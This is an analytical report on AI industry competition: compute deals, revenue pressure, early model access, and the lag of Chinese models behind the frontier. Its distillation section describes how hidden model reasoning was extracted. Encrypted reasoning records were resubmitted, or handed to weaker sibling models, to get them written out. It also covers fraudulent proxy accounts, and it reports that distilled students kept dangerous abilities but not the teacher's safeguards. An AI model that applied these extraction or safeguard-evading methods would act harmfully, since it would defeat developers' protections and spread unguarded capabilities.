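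The same deals may remove other contenders. Executives at one cloud company in the FTC's study agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on models of their own when they had already invested in a partner, so the partnership seems to have replaced a potential competitor. The company that saw its partnership as a "bridge" instead intended to learn from its partner and then compete. Start-ups without a partner may also have been held back, since developers reported waiting several months to rent chips in late 2023.

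Compute deals that keep a developer in the race also give its suppliers some power over it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google were early investors. A cloud company in that position could favour its own models when chips run short. FTC staff said cloud companies might limit access for developers other than their partners, but did not report a case of it. Anthropic's contracts with these three suppliers are mostly non-cancellable, which should protect the capacity already promised, but the suppliers could still refuse to sell it more.

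SpaceX has a clearer way to hold Anthropic back because it can cancel the contract, though doing so would be expensive. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. When an unconfirmed claim that the contract would end in mid-2027 circulated in November, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the reverse to happen. The contract strengthens both SpaceX's AI business and Anthropic while it lasts, but either could lose a lot if it ended suddenly.

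More contenders may not mean faster progress either, because they divide up the people and repeat each other's work. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train large language models. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each run 100 experiments a year, but 60 of their experiments are the same. Together they try 140 different ideas. A single company with their combined staff and chips could try 200, and could also put all the chips into one larger training run. But two companies may make different bets, and a company without a close rival might feel less need to hurry. The FTC's study doesn't measure either effect, and which is larger probably depends on how much of their work companies keep secret.

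### The pressure to earn

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy at least $265.6 billion from suppliers, about 25 times the roughly $10.8 billion of future revenue its customers had contracted for. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

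Under its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. That is 55% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue totaled $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The full rate does not apply until December, by which time revenue will probably be higher. Even so, SpaceX alone would then cost $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter.

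The payments due over the next year imply rapid growth too. In the second quarter Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio with the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, it would need revenue of about $147 billion. Starting from $17 billion a quarter, revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter for a year:

17 × (1.33 + 1.33² + 1.33³ + 1.33⁴) ≈ 147

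Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter, by 47%, but it expects growth to slow. The calculation is rough, because some of the payments are conditional and Anthropic also buys compute outside these commitments. Anthropic could also survive with a much lower ratio, though its margins would be thinner.

One financing agreement puts explicit pressure on Anthropic to meet certain revenue conditions. Anthropic may pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of its rent in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. Both changes would be expensive for Anthropic's existing shareholders. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion more a year, and each dollar converted would buy shares worth about $1.18.

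It is harder to show that this pressure leads to earlier or more frequent releases. A company can also raise revenue by hiring salespeople, changing its prices or signing longer contracts, and Anthropic has offered discounts to customers who commit to a minimum. But customers seem to respond to model quality. Thezvi attributes part of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to rivals having more useful models, and expects the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to help. If that is right, a company with large bills has a strong reason to release a finished model promptly.

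Anthropic has more financial room than these figures suggest. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the payments due in the following year, and it raised more when it went public in November. It would be paying for idle capacity only if demand fell short, and its immediate problem was too little capacity. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices to meet demand, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

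If demand fell short, take-or-pay terms could speed up research directly. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for training, research and serving customers. It would still owe the minimum payments if customers left, so using the spare chips for research would add little to the bill. Such commitments could therefore keep research going at full speed through a drop in revenue, at least until the company ran out of money.

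### Deals that prompt more deals

The timing of the 2025 deals fits the idea that developers respond to one another. OpenAI announced its agreements with Oracle, Nvidia and AMD in the months before Anthropic expanded its partnership with Google in October. The expansion gave Anthropic access to up to a million of Google's chips, and Anthropic signed with Microsoft and Nvidia a month later. A developer that sees a rival reserve scarce capacity has a reason to reserve some too, even if it is unsure how much it will need.

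Growth in demand explains the same sequence at least as well. When Anthropic announced the Google deal, it had almost seven times as many customers worth over $100,000 a year as a year earlier. Muppidi and Huang, who spoke to 14 people with knowledge of the company, its investors or the industry, report that executives realised late in 2025 that they were running out of compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become so popular that the company limited free use of some products and raised some prices. It began its "deal spree" only after that. On this account, Anthropic made the deals to meet demand that already existed.

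There is better evidence of rivalry among the suppliers. At least one cloud company in the FTC's study wanted its partnership partly to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to guarantee its customers' leases to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large buyers. AMD planned to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic while selling it servers. When chip companies compete by helping to finance their customers, developers can order more than they could otherwise afford, whether or not they are responding to rival developers.

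This financing may also make a slowdown more abrupt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that suppliers' guarantees protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If several developers earned less than expected at once, the companies that had lent to them would lose customers and money together. The contracts could therefore speed up development for some years and later interrupt it.

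### Separating cause from effect

Large deals and fast progress would occur together even if the deals caused none of the progress. Better models attract customers, customers increase demand for compute, and investors then finance more compute. Comparing companies with and without large contracts would therefore mostly identify the companies that were already doing well.

Delays unrelated to a developer's prospects would be more informative. If Lambda fails to lease a site in time, for example, Anthropic may lose $34.9 billion of planned capacity for a reason unrelated to its models or customers. A late power connection would have a similar effect. If Anthropic's next models then arrived later than planned, and later than those of rivals with no such delay, the lost capacity would be a likely cause. If they arrived on time, Anthropic probably found a substitute or did not need the capacity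 for training. The comparison should allow for a lag, since Anthropic says it buys capacity 12–18 months in advance.

SpaceX could provide another test in 2027. If it took its chips back to use for Grok, Anthropic would lose compute and xAI would gain it on a known date. If Claude's progress then slowed and Grok's sped up, that would suggest the contract had mainly moved progress from one company to the other. If Claude's progress slowed and Grok's did not speed up, the contract had probably increased the companies' combined progress. A cancellation by Anthropic because demand had fallen would be much weaker evidence, since falling demand could slow its models' progress by itself.

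Testing whether compute bills lead companies to release models sooner would require internal records. These would support the claim if they showed a company shortening its safety tests or bringing forward a launch because of a payment or revenue condition. Google is a useful comparison because it can pay for data centres from its other businesses. If developers with large take-or-pay commitments released models sooner after training than Google did, and the difference widened when their revenue fell short, the contracts would be a plausible explanation.

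Showing that one company's deal prompted a rival's matching deal requires evidence of what executives knew and when. A board paper that justified a purchase by citing a rival's contract would be stronger evidence than two announcements in the same month. The FTC has shown that a regulator can obtain such documents, but it used its orders to ask about competition, not the speed of development.

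## What does early access to a model give a partner or a rival?

A compute partner with rights to a developer's models may also get early access, which means using a model before its general release or in a less restricted version. Early users can start building products sooner, use the model in their own research and engineering, or train another model on its answers.

A head start on products puts pressure on companies selling to the same customers, even if it doesn't improve anyone's next model. Using the model for research can speed up development of the next one. Training on a model's outputs mainly helps followers catch up, since it reproduces abilities that an existing model already has.

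### Microsoft's head start with Bing

Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing on 7 February 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it. Early access therefore gave Microsoft at least five months to develop the product and about five weeks on the market before OpenAI offered GPT-4 to its own customers.

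Google had started to hurry before Bing's launch. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT's success. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that the head of a Google review team had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only a limited experimental launch. In April, Google merged its two AI research groups to speed up their work.

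According to The New York Times, Google employees were shocked to learn in March 2023 that Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, which put an estimated $3 billion of Google's annual revenue at risk. Samsung stayed with Google, and Bing's share of searches remained small. Microsoft's early access seems to have added to the pressure on Google without winning Microsoft much of the market. Bing's separate effect is hard to estimate, though, because ChatGPT had already caused so much alarm.

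### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

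Several of these partners, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, build rival models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the launch partners. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that Amazon would also provide the model through its cloud to organisations on an approved list.

If the partners kept to defensive work, the model gave them safer software but little direct help in building their own models. By using it, they could also learn the most important fact, which was how capable it was. Companies outside the programme learned this too, because Anthropic published test results and examples of the flaws the model had found. A model can therefore serve as a demonstration, as o1 did, even when its release is restricted.

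Anthropic later widened the group but kept control of it. In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also restricted the next version, Mythos 5, then had to withdraw it for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved (*Claude Mythos 5.2* page). From October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

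Most customers waited only days for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whereas most of Anthropic's customers could not use Mythos Preview at all. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began providing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and other customers over the following days. A head start of a few days is probably too short to give a partner much of an advantage in products. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full capability for a small group of testers. In December SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, agreed to offer Astra in a programming tool.

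### The first user is the developer

A developer can use a new model in its own research before any partner receives it. Anthropic's researchers could work with Mythos Preview while the strongest Anthropic model available to most customers was Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that withholds a model from the public may therefore increase its research advantage, even if it does so for safety.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, at which Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic wrote the definition and used its own models to rate the work, so the figure lacks an outside check.

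Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a fairly modest increase in speed. Suppose it refers to working time and Claude finishes its share instantly. The remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so research becomes at most 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead, which would increase the speedup. It also assumes that Claude's experiments take no time, which is much too generous.

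Public results do not show a sustained doubling either. On Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The pace hardly changed, at about 16 points a year compared with about 15 since April 2024. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and it may be too early for it to reflect the faster progress that Amodei says began around summer 2026.

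Competitors can get some of the same help from models that anyone can buy access to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude to develop its internal infrastructure, build training environments for reinforcement learning and research new model designs. If this is true, Alibaba's engineers used Claude for help with their own work, as well as for answers to train the company's Qwen models.

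### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The student's developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the responses.
3. It discards bad responses, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to produce the responses that remain.

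In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's response one token at a time. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A company distilling its own model can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text, which is usually all an outsider has.

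Distillation also helps with problems that a model never solves. The reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1 teaches a model nothing from such problems, but a student model can imitate a teacher's worked solutions. Once the student solves them occasionally, reinforcement learning can improve it further.

The teacher model can also grade answers or write thousands of new practice tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

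The teacher's reasoning is often the most valuable text because it shows how to reach the answer, which for a mathematics problem may be a single number. Developers usually hide the full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so some services send it to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next request.

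That arrangement had a weakness. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these hidden records, submitted them in new conversations and got Claude to write out the reasoning in full. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a paper in which independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by giving a strong model's encrypted record to a weaker model from the same company. The attack stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. The paper is good evidence that the weakness existed, but it cannot show who exploited it.

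### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers would need an indirect route to it. Anthropic describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen credentials. Some also save conversations between Claude and unsuspecting users and sell them to developers, and closing the accounts does not delete those copies.

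Anthropic and OpenAI have published these figures:

| Accused company | Accuser and date of report | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
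| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July |
| People linked to Moonshot AI, and others | OpenAI, September 2026 | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning, from over 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July |

Anthropic also accuses Zhipu AI of extracting Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days, and Xiaomi of training on Claude's responses. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a separate accusation in February, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

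Moonshot AI allegedly went further and passed off Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot had forwarded to Claude over ten days, and says DeepSeek did something similar. If so, the companies gained a better product as well as training data, and some customers who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude.

The February and September figures cannot show how fast distillation grew, because Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. There are also fewer useful training examples than exchanges, since a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges and developers discard bad responses. But Alibaba's alleged total is about 190 times the 800,000 examples that transferred much of R1's reasoning to smaller models, so the amount of text probably did not limit Alibaba.

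It is harder for outsiders to assess who was responsible. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on network addresses, payment methods and other account data. In its February report, it said some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but the underlying records remain private. OpenAI is more tentative. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract reasoning without claiming that they all succeeded, and the company was not sure a single group was behind them. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement.

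In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not replied to questions about an earlier accusation, made in June. After three US agencies warned about Chinese distillation in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that the United States was applying a double standard.

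The ministry is right that the technique is common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. A cloud company in the FTC's study planned to use its partner's outputs in a similar way. Anthropic objects to distillation without permission, and especially to the fraud that makes it possible. Whether a student model's developer had permission matters for law and policy, but it doesn't change how much the model learns from a response.

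### What a student can and cannot learn

The distillation campaigns Anthropic describes targeted programming, the use of software tools and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The company says its own experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that better reasoning carried over to subjects that hardly appeared in the training data, including dangerous ones such as biology, but that Claude's safeguards did not. Anthropic gives few details of these experiments and has an interest in the result, because it wants stricter controls on distillation and chip exports.

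A student model trained on a teacher's responses does not receive the teacher's parameters, and the responses do not show how the teacher's developer trained it or made thousands of chips work together. A student that is too small may imitate the style of an answer but fail to solve a new problem of the same kind. The student's developer also needs a capable model to start from and enough compute to train it. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips.

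Timing limits distillation too, because outsiders cannot copy a model they cannot use. If Alder keeps a finished model to itself for four months, and Birch then needs one month to collect responses and three to train on them, distillation alone will leave Birch at least eight months behind. Collecting responses may take less than a month. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the remaining delay comes from Alder's wait before release and Birch's training time.

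Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which fits this reasoning. But attempts may begin if more organisations get access, since each one has credentials that somebody could steal.

Better defences at one company can also send distillers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had reduced distillers' data collection by 90–99%. It also relays anonymous sources' claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser, and relied heavily on Astra's outputs for their latest models. No published records confirm these claims. If the sources are right, one company's defences do little to slow followers as long as another company sells a model of similar quality.

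### Refusing access to a rival

A developer can also refuse to sell to a competitor, or to a customer that a competitor is buying. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf made a programming tool, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another start-up bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

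WIRED reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 after objecting to OpenAI engineers' use of Claude's programming tools. Anthropic still allowed access for safety tests and comparisons between models. The cutoff was aimed more at research and engineering than at products, though OpenAI had strong models of its own to use instead.

A year later, OpenAI was the one refusing access. SpaceX had agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered models from several developers. SpaceX and that company were already training a model together (Fortune, 2026). The purchase would therefore put OpenAI's models inside a product owned by a direct competitor.

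On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access, with a proposed cut-off of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI could have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

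The refusal would also have helped OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market analyst's commentary, described model access as "a competitive instrument". But it noted that developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models through their own accounts. Cursor would have lost convenience and its contractual right to new models such as Astra.

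OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, which could cover distillation. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

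OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Either would make sense, because refusing a rival means giving up its money. A developer with large compute bills is less free to do that, particularly if the rival can buy a similar model elsewhere.

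## What do Chinese developers show about progress with less compute?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese researchers can still read everything American developers publish. This is the closest thing to an experiment in which compute becomes scarce while published research stays freely available.

### The export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department effectively banned sales to China of advanced chipmaking equipment and of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models. Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, and sold it in China until the department banned that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800s, so R1 is weak evidence about what a developer can do under the full controls.

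The United States later relaxed some of the rules. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but that summer it agreed to grant them. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026. Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs officials were blocking H200 imports, so the chips probably contributed little to the models of spring 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still banned in April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips, but ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that the controls on chipmaking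 equipment have limited how many Huawei can make.

### What each view predicts

If the lead in AI depends on compute, Chinese models should be far behind and falling further back as American companies build more data centres, but if it depends on published research, they should trail by little more than the time it takes to read a paper and train a model.

The compute gap implied by a model's lag depends on how fast frontier training compute grows. Suppose it grows fivefold a year. A model four months behind the frontier is then behind by a factor of 5^(4/12) ≈ 1.7 in compute. If its developer really has a tenth of the leader's compute, the developer must have made up the remaining factor of almost 6 in some other way.

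Methods improve too. If they become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2.5. Even perfect copying would not close a tenfold compute gap to 2.5. Like Birch in the earlier example, a follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would be about ten months behind (log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years). The same formula gives the lag for other gaps:

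| Leader's compute ÷ follower's compute | Lag if both have the same methods |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months |
| 7 | 9 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 20 | 13 months |

A lag shorter than the one in the table would mean either that the follower gets more out of each unit of compute than the leader does, or that someone has measured the lag or the compute wrongly.

A growing lag is hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If Chinese developers' compute grew only as fast as the world's, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to theirs would rise by a third each year, but that would add little more than a month a year to the lag.

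### How large is the compute gap?

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute differ by a factor of more than four. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the US share of frontier AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as American ones in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. MUFG's figures combine estimates for 2025 and 2026 and do not distinguish owning compute from using it, which may explain some of the difference.

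National compute totals are only a rough guide to how much one developer can use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025, but several of them rent much of it to customers. A Chinese company that concentrated its chips on one model could be much closer to OpenAI in compute than China is to the United States.

Comparing individual training runs avoids this problem. The table pairs Chinese models with earlier American models of similar ability, using training compute estimates from Epoch AI.

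| Chinese model | Training compute (FLOP) | Similar American model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 86 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 8 months |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The V4 Pro figure seems to leave out post-training, because it equals 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens, the size of the pre-training run in DeepSeek's paper. The ratios also compare Chinese models with older American ones. American models released in 2026 may have used far more compute than GPT-5, in which case the gap at any one time is larger than a factor of 7 or 8.

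OpenAI got similar results to Chinese developers with a similar amount of compute, so their results don't show a special talent for efficiency. OpenAI used an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model scored 141 on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and slightly below an Alibaba model that used almost the same compute as gpt-oss-120b. The margins of error overlap. OpenAI's result suggests that frontier models took more compute mainly because they came first.

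### How far behind are the models?

Some of the best-known measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. These groups overlap only partly, because Alibaba's most capable models are closed, while OpenAI, Google and Meta have released open-weight models. The two comparisons now have much in common because the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, but in 2023 and 2024 Meta's Llama was a leading open-weight family.

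Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, its researchers looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the frontier model in at least 5% of many random resamples of the benchmark scores.

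This rule favors the follower. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter rule Kimi was at least five months behind at release. The lag can also be calculated from the average gap, which was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which puts the followers about seven months behind (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years). Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023, open or closed, is also seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

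In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this exercise as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

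AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. It warned that the results do not measure other abilities. They also do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, as 6 to 7 months behind. That may be an early sign of the jump, though the two organisations use different tests.

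The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI tested V4 Pro in five areas, from hacking to mathematics, and concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. It used a model from school testing in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The researchers chose the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, then rescaled them so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released in the same week, scored 1,260. On a typical task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with a model six months older overall and with one four months older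 in hacking, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

DeepSeek's own estimate is shorter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, puts V4 Pro's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of benchmark explains much of the difference. CAISI estimates that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks about as good as American models that were only two months old. It did worse on tests whose questions are not public. On one that involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%.

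Developers can optimise their models for public benchmarks, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that these benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and some hosts may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

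Exaggeration by Chinese companies is probably not the main problem. SPAR (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and found the developers' figures 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference in this gap between Chinese and American developers was not statistically significant. CAISI's finding concerns which tests a developer reports, and comparing scores on the same test cannot detect that. SPAR's estimate of the lag varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

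Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares very differently with leading models depending on the task. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a ranking of website programming, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". A few days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2% on a programming test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5's 74.0%, but a single result measured by the developer cannot establish that Chinese models no longer lag.

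Tests with private questions deserve the most weight as measures of general ability, so a lag of 6 to 8 months is more believable than one of 4. The earlier table gives a similar lag for a developer with equally good methods and a fifth to a seventh of the leader's compute. If the leader actually has closer to 20 times as much compute, the lag is much shorter than copying alone can explain.

### What the developers say

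DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him but draws a more optimistic lesson from DeepSeek. The company trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3. These figures cover only the final training runs, not earlier experiments.

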